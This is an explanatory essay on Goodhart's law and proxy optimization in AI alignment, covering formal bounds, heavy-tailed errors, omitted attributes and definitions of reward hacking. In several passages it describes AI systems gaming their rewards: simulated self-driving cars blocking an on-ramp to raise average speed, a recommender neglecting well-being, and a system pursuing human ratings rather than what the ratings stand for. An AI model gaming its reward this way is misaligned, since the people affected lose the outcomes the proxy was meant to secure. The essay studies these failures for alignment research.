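# Goodhart's law as optimization beyond the region where a proxy is valid

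## Proxies, Goodhart's law and the situations a proxy was checked on

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stands for once someone selects hard for high values of it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in the 1970s. People have since applied it to school testing, research funding, social networks and machine learning. It is especially relevant to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because designers usually train a system on a measurable substitute for something they cannot measure.

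In one version of Goodhart's law, people check a measure on a range of situations, find that it works there, and then optimize it. The optimization produces situations outside that range, where the measure can give a high score to a bad outcome.

### The nail factory

John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) retells a well-known illustration as a story, not as documented history. In the story, Soviet planners reward a nail factory for the number of nails it makes and punish it for low numbers. Within a few years it is making enormous quantities of tiny nails, closer to thumbtacks, that hold nothing together. The planners switch to rewarding total weight, and the factory makes heavy lumps of steel that are about as useless.

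The story contains everything that the more formal versions need. A *state* is a full description of the situation being judged, which here is a year's output, including the number, size and quality of the nails. The *true utility*, written V, gives each state a number for how good it is by the planners' own standards, which here means how useful the nails are. The planners' forms don't record V, so they work with a *proxy*, written U, such as the count or the weight. A *policy* is a rule for choosing what to do, and each policy the managers might follow leads to a state or a spread of possible states. *Optimization* is the search for a policy that scores high on U.

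Before anyone offered a reward for the count, factories produced a range of outputs, some more often than others. This spread is the *base distribution*, the probability distribution over states, actions or outputs on which the planners had grounds to trust the proxy. *Optimization pressure* is how far the search pulls the results away from the base distribution.

Suppose, using invented figures, that factories had always made nails of between 5 and 20 grams because carpenters wanted those. Factories that made more nails were nearly always more useful, so the planners were right to connect the count with usefulness. A tonne of steel yields 100,000 ten-gram nails, but it also yields a million one-gram nails, which score ten times as high and are almost useless. No factory had ever made one-gram nails, so the planners could have studied their records for years without finding a case in which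 the count misled them. Rewarding weight instead moved the problem to the other end of the range, where a single one-kilogram spike earns as much as a hundred ten-gram nails.

Stuart Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* uses a nail factory to separate a weak reading of the law from a strong one. The proxy, U, counts straight pieces of metal, and the goal, V, counts true nails. The weak reading is only that U and V differ by some amount W, so that V = U + W. If an agent doesn't know which way the proxy errs, and so treats W and −W as equally likely, the expected value of W is zero whatever the agent does. An agent that knows only this and wants to maximize expected V will therefore maximize U.

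The strong reading is what people normally have in mind: maximizing the proxy leaves them worse off, by their own standard, than some default course would have. Write π₀ for the default policy and π\* for the policy that maximizes U. The strong reading is then

E[V | π\*] < E[V | π₀],

and putting U + W in place of V turns this into

E[W | π₀] − E[W | π\*] > E[U | π\*] − E[U | π₀] ≥ 0.

Moving from π₀ to π\* lowers W by more than it raises U. This isn't logically necessary. Armstrong points to the mirror-image utility U − W, which in his factory equals twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of true nails. Someone with that utility would do very well out of a factory that maximized metal. It is an odd thing to want, though, and people who invoke Goodhart's law have tacitly ruled it out. The strong reading is therefore partly a claim about what people want, as well as about measurement.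 Alignment researchers use *Goodharting* in line with the strong reading, to mean optimizing a proxy past the point where doing so still serves the true utility.

### What Goodhart wrote

Goodhart's original claim, from a 1975 paper on British monetary management, is narrower than most of what is now called Goodhart's law. He wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The regularities he meant linked the amount of money that people and firms held to incomes and interest rates. Economists had estimated those links from past data, and the British authorities hoped to use them to steer the growth of the money supply. The relationships broke down in the early 1970s, as the authorities came to rely on the estimates.

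Those regularities also had a base distribution, the years from which the economists had estimated them. In other respects, Goodhart's original law differs from the modern use. Manheim and Garrabrant remark that later writers have stretched the law, perhaps so far that its meaning is ambiguous. They add that much the same happened to two related ideas, Campbell's law about social indicators and the Lucas critique in macroeconomics. They also say that their own categories do not match what any of the originators discussed.

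### Four mechanisms

Scott Garrabrant introduced the categories, distinguishing at least four mechanisms behind failures of this kind, and then developed them further with David Manheim. In their model, a regulator who cannot observe the goal sets a threshold and admits only states whose proxy score reaches it. A higher threshold means more selection pressure.

The mildest mechanism is *regressional*. The proxy equals the true utility plus random noise, so selecting for a high proxy value selects for both. An employer who hires the top scorer on an entrance test gets an able person who was probably also lucky that day. If ability and luck are independent, follow bell curves and vary by the same amount, a candidate who scores 30 points above average is expected to be only 15 points above average in ability. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect the most fundamental because every inexact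 measure has it. In this simple model, a stricter cut-off still raises the average ability of those hired, but by less than their scores suggest.

In the *causal* mechanism, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. A company may use an accurate model of wind speeds to choose sites for windmills, then build so many that they slow the wind. A cruder example is a teacher who raises pupils' grades by rewriting them, although the pupils have learned nothing more. Coaching in exam technique falls between these two cases. It raises marks on two related tests together, and any remaining correlation between the tests depends on other factors and is likely to be weaker. The pupils may be no worse off, but more coaching of the same sort will help less and less.

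*Adversarial* failures need a second agent with goals of its own. The usual example is again of doubtful history: British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid a bounty on dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more snakes than before. These failures can also happen without a bounty. Suppose the regulator's proxy is the regulator's goal plus an irrelevant quantity X, which is negative as often as positive. An agent who knows this can act first and favour states in which the agent's own goal multiplied by X is large. Over the full set of states, that product is uncorrelated with the agent's goal. The regulator then selects for a high proxy score, which favours states with a large positive X. Among those states, a large product goes with a large value of the agent's goal, so the regulator's selection also advances the agent's goal.

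The *extremal* mechanism is closest to the subject here. States in which the proxy takes an extreme value may be very different from the ordinary states in which people observed its relationship to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to out-of-sample prediction in statistics, and divide the mechanism into two forms.

In one form of Goodhart's law, a single relationship holds everywhere, but people have fitted too simple a model to a narrow range of it. Suppose that x units of fertilizer improve a harvest by x − x²/100, and that a farmer has only tried amounts between 0 and 5. In that range the squared term never exceeds a quarter of a unit, so the rule "the gain equals x" looks almost exact. But the actual gain peaks at 25 when x is 50, and falls back to zero when x is 100. The rule still predicts that more fertilizer is better, so a farmer who maximizes the predicted gain will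 ruin the crop. The same problem occurs in machine learning when someone fits a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the available data. Selecting for high values on the fitted curve then leads to the regions where those terms are large.

The other form is a change of regime, in which the relationship itself changes past some boundary. A perfect fit to the observed region doesn't guard against this. Wind gauges may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they were built for, so the relationship between measured wind and storm damage changes at that speed. Wind speed also varies with height differently inside the atmospheric boundary layer (the lowest part of the air, where friction with the ground matters) than above it.

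A commenter on *All I know is Goodhart* gave an example in which optimizing a proxy first raises the true utility and then lowers it. Let the true utility be V = x + 2y. In all of someone's experience y has stayed at 10 while x has varied between 1 and 4, so this person has never noticed that y matters and adopts x as the proxy. Unknown to them, x and y draw on a common pool of resources, and x + y cannot exceed 20. At the start x is 2 and V is 22. As x rises to 10, V rises to 30, which is higher than the person has ever experienced. After that, each further unit of x uses up a unit of y, and V falls by one. V is back to 22 at x = 18. At x = 20 the proxy is at its maximum, y is zero and V is 20, lower than at the start. The commenter concluded that even someone who knew that V was a sum of linear terms, that exactly one term was missing from the proxy and that the limit on resources was linear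 could not tell from those facts where to stop. If the pool had been fully used from the start, the first increase in x would have lowered V, and if the pool were unlimited, there would be no reason to stop.

The nail factory fits under two of the four headings. One-gram nails are an extremal failure because the count had never been tested on such nails. The case is also adversarial because the managers, not the planners, sought out those nails in response to a reward. Manheim and Garrabrant allow for this overlap, since an adversary in their scheme does damage through the other three mechanisms by actively searching for states in which the proxy is wrong.

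Some measures hold up under optimization. *Why Agent Foundations?* gives an example from electronics. Engineers worry that a secure device may leak information by radio, so they design it to make the leaked signal have zero correlation with the signals inside. An eavesdropper still recovers the information from subtler statistical patterns. If the engineers had ensured zero *mutual information*, which means that one signal reveals nothing about the other, the eavesdropper could have learned nothing from the leaked signal. This is compatible with Manheim and Garrabrant's claim about noise, which covers inexact measures, because zero mutual information states exactly what the engineers wanted. Wentworth regards the ability to find such formulations as rare. He also notes that good nails exist thanks mainly to competitive markets and reputation, which produced them long before anyone had a mathematical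 theory of either. People have no exact measure for most of what they care about, so it matters a great deal in which situations they checked the inexact one.

### The claim about debate

Vanessa Kosoy proposed combining debate, a training method in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge, with quantilization, in which an agent samples from the better part of the base distribution instead of taking the single highest-scoring option. In an online exchange among alignment researchers, a commenter doubted that this addressed goodharting directly enough. The commenter argued that optimizing a system for a proxy moves its state out of distribution, where the proxy generalizes wrongly, and that this is probably as true of debate as of settings with explicit states and utilities.

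The brief reply leaves three questions open. Why would a proxy that has passed every check fail in this way, rather than just be slightly inaccurate? Does debate avoid this failure, given that the judge hears the opponent's objections before ruling? How much of the problem does quantilization solve?

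## Why the failure is one of generalization and not of approximation

A proxy that is slightly wrong everywhere does little damage, however hard anyone optimizes it. John Wentworth has made this point, and the proof is short. Suppose that U never differs from V by more than some amount ε, whatever the option. Let p be the option with the highest U, and let b be the option with the highest V. Then

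V(p) ≥ U(p) − ε ≥ U(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the error bound. The middle step holds because no option has a higher U than p. Maximizing the proxy therefore gives a result at most 2ε below the best possible one. The loss reaches 2ε only if the proxy underrates the best option by ε and overrates the chosen one by ε.

The bound doesn't depend on how many options there are or how thoroughly anyone searches them. If a company misjudges the profit from every project by at most £1,000, the project with the highest estimate will earn at most £2,000 less than the best project would, whether the company compares ten projects or ten million. Conversely, if the option that maximizes a proxy is worse than the best option by L, the proxy must be wrong by at least L/2 about at least one of the two. Serious Goodharting therefore requires the proxy to be badly wrong about some options.

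Not every large error matters, though. The proof only requires that U doesn't greatly overrate the chosen option or greatly underrate the best one. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a written dialogue about training AI systems on people's ratings, similarly notes that a proxy can sometimes be further off where both it and the true utility are very low. If a proxy gives a disaster −5,000 when its true utility is −1,000, the error is huge, but it doesn't make a maximizer more likely to choose the disaster. Giving a bad outcome a high score is far more dangerous, because a maximizer might then choose it.

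### A thousand plans

A proxy can pass a check and still fail badly. In a hypothetical case, a planner has 1,000 possible plans, all equally likely under the base distribution.

| | Number of plans | Proxy U | True utility V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plans | 990 | spread evenly from 0 to 100 | equal to U |
| Strange plans | 10 | 120 | −1,000 |

The ordinary plans have an average V of 50, so a plan picked at random has an expected V of (990 × 50 − 10 × 1,000) / 1,000 = 39.5. A planner who maximizes U picks a strange plan and gets a V of −1,000. The best plan has a V of 100, so maximizing the proxy loses 1,100. By the argument above, the proxy must be off by at least 550 on some plan, and it is off by 1,120 on every strange plan.

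A planner who tests 50 plans at random has about a 60% chance of missing all ten strange ones. In that case, the proxy will match the true utility exactly on every plan tested, so measuring those plans more precisely wouldn't help. The relationship between the proxy and the true utility holds for ordinary plans but doesn't extend to strange ones. Machine-learning researchers call this a failure of *generalization*.

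One speaker in the dialogue on human ratings doubted that Goodhart problems are always failures of generalization. At 20, the speaker had set out to read as many pages as possible each day, and had predictably drifted towards lighter books. To the speaker, page counts seemed to have been an imperfect measure of the aim all along, rather than one that failed in an unfamiliar setting. The case still fits the bound, because if switching to light books made the reading much less valuable, page counts must have overrated light books by a lot. But the region where a proxy fails can be familiar. Light books had always been available, though they had presumably made up only a small part of the reading that made page counts look like a good measure.

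The dialogue also gives an everyday example of people misjudging their own happiness. A visitor may spend 95% of a day at a theme park in queues, but remember the day as only about 30% queues. A park that maximized remembered enjoyment would have too little reason to shorten the queues. The speaker offered this mild failure only as a first step towards worse ones.

### When the error is random noise

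A rival model treats the proxy as the true utility plus a random error, U = V + X, with no separate region in which the proxy fails. X is *independent* of V, so knowing how good a plan is gives no information about the error in its score. This is the regressional mechanism in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* treats optimization as keeping only the plans whose U exceeds some threshold, and works out how their average V changes as the threshold rises. The result depends on the *tail* of the error, which is how quickly the probability of an error falls as the error gets larger.

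Suppose half of all plans are worth 0 and half are worth 10, and the errors in their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. To score at least 50, a worthless plan needs an error of at least five standard deviations, while a good plan needs only four. Errors of four standard deviations or more are about 110 times as common as errors of five or more, so nearly every plan that scores at least 50 is a good one. Raising the threshold increases this ratio.

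Suppose instead that the chance of an error greater than x is 1/x³. At a threshold of 50, a good plan is about twice as likely to pass as a worthless one. At a threshold of 1,000, it is only 3% more likely to pass, because an error above 1,000 is almost as likely as one above 990. The plans that pass are almost evenly split between good and worthless, as they were before selection.

A bell curve has a light tail, and the 1/x³ rule gives a heavy one. The general result in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* is that if X is heavy-tailed (in a slightly strengthened sense) and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, then

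E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as the threshold t → ∞.

All the selection favors large errors. If the tail of X is lighter than exponential and V has no upper limit, the average V of the selected plans grows without limit. The boundary between the two cases is therefore quite sharp, and a designer who assumes bell curves out of habit may misjudge which case applies.

"Catastrophic" here means only that strong selection ends up no better than choosing at random. With independent errors, it can't do worse than that on average, because a high total is never evidence that V is low.

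*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses the same sum through the correlation between the measure and the goal among the top scorers. When the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential curve, the average V rises to a plateau. Further selection then neither helps nor harms, which the paper calls a weak Goodhart's law. When the goal and the error both follow bell curves, the correlation fades to zero, but extremely slowly.

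Their strong version, in which the correlation turns negative, occurs when the error follows a power law such as 1/x³ and the goal is bounded. A poor plan needs a larger error than a good plan to reach the threshold. Under a power law, plans that need a larger error also overshoot the threshold by more on average, so among the plans that pass, the poor ones tend to score highest. As selection gets stricter, average V first rises, then drops sharply back to what it was without selection.

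El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that if a measure with this kind of error has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal, selecting anything narrower than about the top 14% may be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. But the worst outcome in this model is a return to the starting average, which is far milder than the fall from 39.5 to −1,000 in the example of the thousand plans.

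### When the error depends on the plan

Large errors do much less harm when they are independent of V. If we add 1,120 to the scores of ten plans picked at random from 1,000 ordinary ones, the errors are as large and as common as they were for the strange plans. But a maximizer will then choose the best of those ten, whose V averages about 91. The errors in the original example were disastrous because they all fell on terrible plans.

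A published review of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* considers the model's independence assumption implausible because people usually worry about Goodhart's law when a proxy behaves differently in different domains. The proxy U approximates V well in the ordinary domain that led people to choose it, but elsewhere it may be unrelated to V or even decrease as V increases. Smiles on human-looking faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world that contains far more lifeless replicas than humans. An expert who reads a research proposal normally forms a fair opinion of it, but not if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation.

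The post acknowledges much of this. It describes its two strongest assumptions as independence and the idea that optimization works like selection above a threshold. It also says that more complicated plans are likely to have larger effects and be harder to evaluate, so the spread of V and the spread of the error would grow together. This dependence could help in some cases, since anyone can check a formal proof efficiently.

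When the error is not independent of V, a more accurate proxy can give worse results under strong selection. Suppose V and the error follow bell curves with standard deviations of 1 and 2, respectively. If they are independent, stronger selection raises the average V without limit. Now suppose the error is removed for every plan whose V is below −1 or above 1. The proxy is more accurate, but strong selection no longer raises the average V above 1. Only middling plans can still have a large positive error, and at high thresholds they outnumber the excellent plans, which must reach the threshold through V alone.

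El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that stricter selection on a proxy can drive the average V of the selected options towards minus infinity. In their construction, the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of V, so the proxy looks equally reliable for good and bad options. Only the thickness of the error's tail varies, and it is thickest where V is lowest.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated an algorithm that makes 100 recommendations to a user, adjusting each one according to whether the user asks for more or less of something. The user's requests drift towards what they have already seen, and the measure of satisfaction underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest measured satisfaction scored 61,099 on the measure but only 986 on the goal, while the best setting for the goal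 scored 56,539 on it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard the simulation as compelling evidence about real systems, but it does illustrate the pattern that the 2ε bound requires, in which a proxy does reasonably well across the whole range and is very wrong at the point that optimization selects.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that goal and error are independent in two cases. In the first, goal and error jointly follow bell curves and may be correlated. If the goal varies more than the error, average V keeps rising in proportion to the threshold, even though the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers goes to zero. They call this benign, but the result is reassuring only within narrow limits. Joint bell curves imply that a single straight line relates the proxy to the expected goal at every level, which excludes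 any proxy that works in one region and fails in another.

In their second case, the error is heavy-tailed and large errors tend to occur with low values of the goal. Strong selection now drives the goal to its minimum. It does so faster when the error's tail is lighter, the opposite of what the independent model would suggest, because under this particular link a lighter tail means that a given large error occurs with an even lower goal value. Majka and El-Mhamdi presented the work as a workshop poster and chose the link between goal and error themselves, so the result shows that this can happen, not that it usually does. But it does show that predicting the effect of strong selection requires knowing which plans have the large errors as well as how heavy the tail is.

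### The reverse Goodhart problem

Large errors are necessary for serious Goodharting but not sufficient, because a proxy may also underrate the outcomes it leads to. Stuart Armstrong makes this objection in *The reverse Goodhart problem*. He grants that maximizing the proxy U will almost certainly raise the true value V by less than maximizing V directly would, which is close to a tautology. But that doesn't establish the strong reading of Goodhart's law, in which people end up worse off.

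The utility V′ = 2U − V is the mirror-image utility that Armstrong wrote as U − W in *All I know is Goodhart*. It equals U wherever U and V agree, and wherever V falls below U, it exceeds U by the same amount. In the thousand-plan example, the strange plans have a V′ of 240 + 1,000 = 1,240. A planner with this utility would get the best possible result by maximizing U.

Every test on ordinary plans gives the same result for V and V′, and the errors are the same size. The planner therefore cannot use the tests or the 2ε bound to determine whether to expect −1,000 or 1,240. Armstrong also gives a less contrived example, in which someone cares about the total or average welfare of a population but maximizes the welfare of whoever is worst off. This proxy is more cautious than the true utility, which can rise faster than the proxy.

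Some replies to Armstrong appeal to simplicity. If U is GDP and V is human flourishing, then V′ is "twice GDP minus human flourishing", which is more complicated to want. Armstrong answers that U is easy to define by assumption, so V′ is hardly harder to define than V. This seems right about the definitions, but it doesn't explain why anybody would have such a goal.

A better reply is that a correlation within one range of situations isn't in itself a reason to expect the same correlation far outside that range. Some pairs of quantities do have such a reason. An object's mass tracks its number of protons and neutrons because of physical law, so the link survives a great deal of optimization. V′ will tend to track U because U is part of its definition. GDP and flourishing have no comparable link, so once a powerful optimizer pushes GDP far beyond its familiar range, flourishing should fall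 back towards its average. Like the independent-noise model, this argument alone doesn't establish that the result will be a disaster, because falling back to an average is disastrous only if the average outcome in the new region is terrible.

The idea that good outcomes are a small target fills this gap. It holds that people value a narrow set of arrangements of the world, so an outcome that nobody has steered towards that set will probably miss it. One commenter compared a proxy to a rifle whose sights are an inch off. If the score is minus the distance in inches from the bullseye, the score judged by the faulty sights never differs from the true score by more than one point, and the shooter loses one point. The 2ε bound covers this harmless sort of error. The commenter expected disaster only when someone forgets a whole dimension, like a shooter who aims well from left to right but puts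 no limit on how far the bullet travels. The commenter also pointed out that nobody gets to draw the bullseye after the shot, which is in effect what choosing V′ to suit U does.

Lucky misses remain possible. Suppose one of the ten strange plans is a windfall, the other nine are still worth −1,000 each, and the maximizer chooses among the ten at random because their scores are tied. The windfall would have to be worth 9,500 for maximizing U to do as well, on average, as picking any of the thousand plans at random. The small-target reply therefore depends on windfalls being rare and not enormous compared with the losses. Whether they are is a judgement about human values and the world that can't be settled by mathematics.

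### What the proxy leaves out

Competition for resources gives a more specific reason to expect losses, which *Constructing Goodhart* explains with the nail factory. A manager can safely use the number of nails to decide how many machines to run, because in the post's simplified factory the number of machines affects the value of the output only through the number of nails. The same isn't true of the mould, because a smaller mould yields more nails but also makes them smaller. If the factory had started with a random mould, it might just as well have been making giant, useless nails, and shrinking the mould would have improved both number and size.

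Real factories rarely start from random settings. When a change improves one thing and harms nothing else, people tend to agree on it quickly and make it, which leaves only trade-offs. A factory that has used up its easy improvements is *Pareto-optimal*, which means it can't improve in one way without getting worse in another. Raising the proxy further must then harm something else. The first increases may still be worthwhile, for instance if the factory has been making too few nails because its quality standards are too strict, but further increases eventually do more harm than good.

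A commenter on the post reduced this to two dimensions. Let V = x + y, and let resources limit x² + y² to at most 2. The best point is x = y = 1, where V is 2. Someone who can measure only x and maximizes it ends up at x ≈ 1.41 and y = 0, where V is about 1.41. While resources are left over, raising x without changing y always increases V, which is why x looked like a good proxy. Raising x requires lowering y only once the resource limit is reached.

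Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version. In their model, a state consists of L attributes, and the true utility strictly increases with each of them. Each attribute uses up resources and has a lowest possible value. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes. Their first theorem is that if optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the optimizer could lower one of the missing attributes slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

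Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition under which optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually makes true utility arbitrarily low, provided that some omitted attribute can itself fall far enough. The condition is that nobody can keep trading one attribute for another forever without either exceeding the resource limit or pushing true utility below any given level. They also show that this condition is necessary, since without it some incomplete proxies can be optimized without making true utility arbitrarily low.

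Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. The best allocation gives each a value of 5, for a total utility of 20. If the proxy adds up only revenue and engagement, and no quantity can fall below zero, maximizing it gives those two about 7.1 each and leaves nothing for diversity or well-being, for a total utility of about 14.1. In their simulations, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly, whichever two attributes the proxy contained.

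In the two-dimensional example, suppose that y has always stayed close to 1, so that x + 1 looks like a perfect proxy for x + y. Armstrong's V′, the mirror-image utility, is then x − y + 2. A person with that utility would dislike y and be glad to see the optimizer remove it. The omitted-features reply therefore depends on the claim that proxies mostly leave out things that people want. That is easy to believe when the omissions are nail strength or community well-being, but it is a fact about people and their measures. Armstrong accepts that some such explanation is plausible.

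Critics object that the model assumes its conclusion. If every valued attribute always uses up resources, trade-offs are unavoidable, but many real changes improve several things at once. The argument about Pareto-optimal starting points partly answers this objection, because people tend to make the easy joint improvements first, though a new technology could still create more of them.

A related objection is that leaving things out of a proxy may turn out to be a modest problem in practice. Many of the things people value rise and fall together across the states that anyone can easily reach, partly because each action an agent takes affects many attributes at once, so the agent can't set every attribute separately. Changing one valued thing independently of a dozen others takes considerable ability, so at any given level of ability there is a margin of error within which a proxy is good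 enough. That margin shrinks as AI systems become more capable, but they may also get better at learning what people want. On this view the danger is real but depends on which happens faster, which isn't obvious and which the theorem can't settle.

In the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one speaker hoped that a trillion varied examples of happy situations would pin down the concept of happiness along every dimension that matters. A system might then replace biological people with digital copies, which the speaker could accept, but it wouldn't replace them with unconscious puppets. The other speaker agreed that a system could well form a roughly human concept of happiness, even without labelled examples, but expected that under strong optimization for human ratings it would end up pursuing the rating process instead of the concept. If so, a better understanding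 of human values wouldn't by itself produce a better proxy, because the result depends on whether the system optimizes the concept or the rating process.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem but thinks their second uses the wrong condition. He considers two features, x and y, each at least zero, with utility V = x + y and a resource limit of 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximizing x alone leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. This lowers V from 6 to 4.25 for someone who started at (3, 3), but raises it from 4 to 4.25 for someone who started at (2, 2). The condition holds in both cases, so it can't distinguish harm from benefit. It also excludes any utility function with a lower bound, although proxies can clearly fail for people with such utilities.

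Neth's replacement condition, Actual Balance, compares outcomes with the present. It requires that some feature missing from the proxy is currently above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. Given the first theorem, maximizing the proxy must then lead to a worse state than the present. A university department that counts publications meets the condition if publishing only insignificant papers, however many, would leave it worse off than today. The condition needs only a ranking of states from better to worse, without exact quantities of value. It holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2).

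Actual Balance is also a reasonable answer to Armstrong, because it makes explicit what people must believe about their values and their present situation before they can expect a loss. But it only concerns the end point of optimization. Neth allows that a proxy may be "locally valid", meaning that raising it also raises true utility near the starting point. Neither his conditions nor the theorems determine how far from that point the proxy can still be trusted.

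## What it means for a proxy to be valid in a region

Neth's "locally valid" concerns only the direction in which true utility moves. People who say that a proxy works within some range often mean something else. Some mean that U is close to V in every situation in the range. Others mean that U doesn't exceed V by much on average, or that U and V tend to rise and fall together. Still others mean the range of situations in which "good" has a definite meaning. A proxy can pass one of these tests and fail another, so the border of the valid region depends on the test.

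### Close at every point

Let S be a set of situations. U is *pointwise valid* on S if

|U(s) − V(s)| ≤ ε for every s in S.

The 2ε bound then holds for any search confined to S. In the thousand-plan example, U is pointwise valid with ε = 0 on the 990 ordinary plans. The bound doesn't protect a planner whose search includes the strange plans, because the definition doesn't keep the search inside S.

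One remedy is to require the proxy to stay within a fixed distance ε of the true reward everywhere. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) note in *Correlated Proxies* that some research on reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it) makes this assumption, but they argue that many realistic failures don't fit it. In a traffic simulation, for instance, a designer might use average speed as a proxy for short commutes. Self-driving cars can raise the average by blocking an on-ramp, which keeps the highway fast while the drivers on the ramp wait indefinitely. Because their wait has no limit, the gap between the proxy and the true reward can exceed any fixed ε.

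Pointwise closeness also requires a common scale. Decision theorists usually treat V and aV + b, where a is positive, as the same utility function because both rank all gambles the same way. Whether U is within five units of V then depends on which version we use. The condition makes sense for profits in pounds, but for human welfare someone must first choose the units.

### Small overestimates on average

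Jessica Taylor's condition, in *Another view of quantilizers*, replaces the set S with a base distribution. She assumes that the proxy is not far wrong on average under that distribution, and then asks how an agent should act if V is as unfavorable as this allows. In that worst case only overestimates matter, since an adversary choosing V to spoil the agent's plans would never set it above U. The condition can therefore take the form

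E[max(U − V, 0)] ≤ c, with the average taken over the base distribution.

In the thousand-plan example, 1% of plans are overrated by 1,120 and the rest are exact, so the average overestimate is 11.2. An option with base probability p can be overrated by as much as c/p without breaking the condition. Even with c = 11.2, which looks tolerable for a proxy that runs from 0 to 120, a single plan out of the thousand could be overrated by 11,200. Taylor objects to maximizing U because the maximum may be such a rare option, and her case for quantilization starts from this objection.

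The average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. If U exceeded V by exactly 11.2 for all thousand plans, the average would be the same, but the plan with the highest U would also have the highest V.

### Correlated under a base policy

Laidlaw and his co-authors argue that designers choose a proxy because it seems to capture the goal under some familiar distribution of behavior. They represent that behavior by a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. In the notation used here, U is an *r-correlated proxy* if

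E[ (U − μ_U)/σ_U × (V − μ_V)/σ_V ] = r, with r > 0.

The average is taken over the situations and actions that the base policy produces, weighted by how often it produces them, with later steps counting for less. The μ's and σ's are the means and standard deviations of U and V under the same weighting. Changing V to aV + b leaves r unchanged, so U and V don't have to share a scale.

*Reward hacking* then occurs when a policy π, optimized for such a proxy, does worse than the base policy:

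E[V | π] < E[V | π_base].

The proxy is *hackable* if some policy that maximizes it has this result. The inequality is Armstrong's strong reading of Goodhart's law, except that the default policy is the one under which the proxy was correlated with the goal.

The definition requires r > 0 to rule out proxies like −V, which would certainly lower V if optimized but was never a reasonable proxy. It also includes a comparison with the base policy, so Laidlaw and colleagues don't count mediocre results as reward hacking if they are still better than what the base policy achieves. An earlier definition of an "unhackable" proxy, by other researchers, turned out to allow only rescaled versions of the true reward, which is too strict to be of much use.

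The definition also covers learned proxies, such as a *reward model*, which learns to predict human ratings and serves as the proxy in training. If it predicts well on the kind of outputs that people rated, it will correlate with the true reward on those outputs. On other outputs, the two can differ by any amount.

A correlation does give some protection away from the base policy, but the protection weakens with distance. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

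(E[V | π] − E[V | π_base]) / σ_V ≥ (1/r) × [ (E[U | π] − E[U | π_base]) / σ_U − √((1 − r²) χ²) ].

Here χ² measures how far π has moved from the base policy. It is the average *density ratio* minus one, where the density ratio is how many times more likely π is to produce an outcome than the base policy is. The bound applies only if π never produces an outcome that has zero probability under the base policy.

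Suppose that r is 0.9 and that proxy scores follow a bell curve. A policy that keeps only the top half of outcomes by U has a density ratio of 2, so χ² is 1. The average U rises by about 0.8 standard deviations, and the theorem guarantees that the average V rises by at least 0.4. If the policy keeps only the top 1%, χ² is 99 and the average U rises by 2.7 standard deviations, but the bound allows the average V to fall by about 1.9. Once the policy keeps less than roughly the top 4%, the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement in V. Because this is a worst-case bound, V might well keep rising under stricter selection, but a correlation of 0.9 alone can't establish that it will.

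### How the three measures come apart

In the thousand-plan example, the correlation between U and V is only about 0.03, even though U is exact for 99% of plans, because the ten strange plans are so bad that they account for most of the variation in V. Small changes to the example make the three measures diverge further.

| Version of the example | Plans rated exactly | Average overestimate | Correlation | V of a plan with the highest U |
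|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first stated | 99% | 11.2 | 0.03 | −1,000 |
| Strange plans worth −1,150 | 99% | 12.7 | just below 0 | −1,150 |
| Every plan overrated by 11.2 | 0% | 11.2 | 1 | 108.8, the best available |
| Strange plans available, but absent from the base distribution | 100% | 0 | 1 | −1,000 |

The second version is awkward for the correlation definition. Making the strange plans slightly worse turns the correlation negative, so U no longer counts as a proxy and maximizing it no longer counts as reward hacking, even though the planner loses more than before. This problem comes from setting the threshold at zero and affects only proxies that were barely correlated, but it shows how much a few rare disasters can change r.

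The strange plans also make r hard to estimate. A planner who checks 50 plans and misses all the strange ones will measure a correlation of exactly 1. If one of the 50 is strange, the measured correlation will typically be about −0.14. Neither figure is close to the true value of 0.03, and a planner who measures 1 can't tell from that result whether the sample missed any strange plans.

In the last version, U passes all three tests perfectly, yet maximizing it still leads to a V of −1,000. The tests (pointwise validity on the ordinary plans, a small average overestimate and a high correlation) don't constrain V in situations that the base distribution never produces.

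### Where "good" is settled

The commenter who criticized Kosoy's proposal meant a different kind of region. In this account, Goodharting happens when people use "good" as a target in situations where it is undefined, uncertain or contentious. An agent avoids Goodharting by optimizing only where the word is better defined, and the base distribution is a rough, quantitative description of where that is. Kosoy answered that the proxy in debate, the judge's ruling, is perfectly well defined. But the ruling only defines U, so V could still be undefined in some debates.

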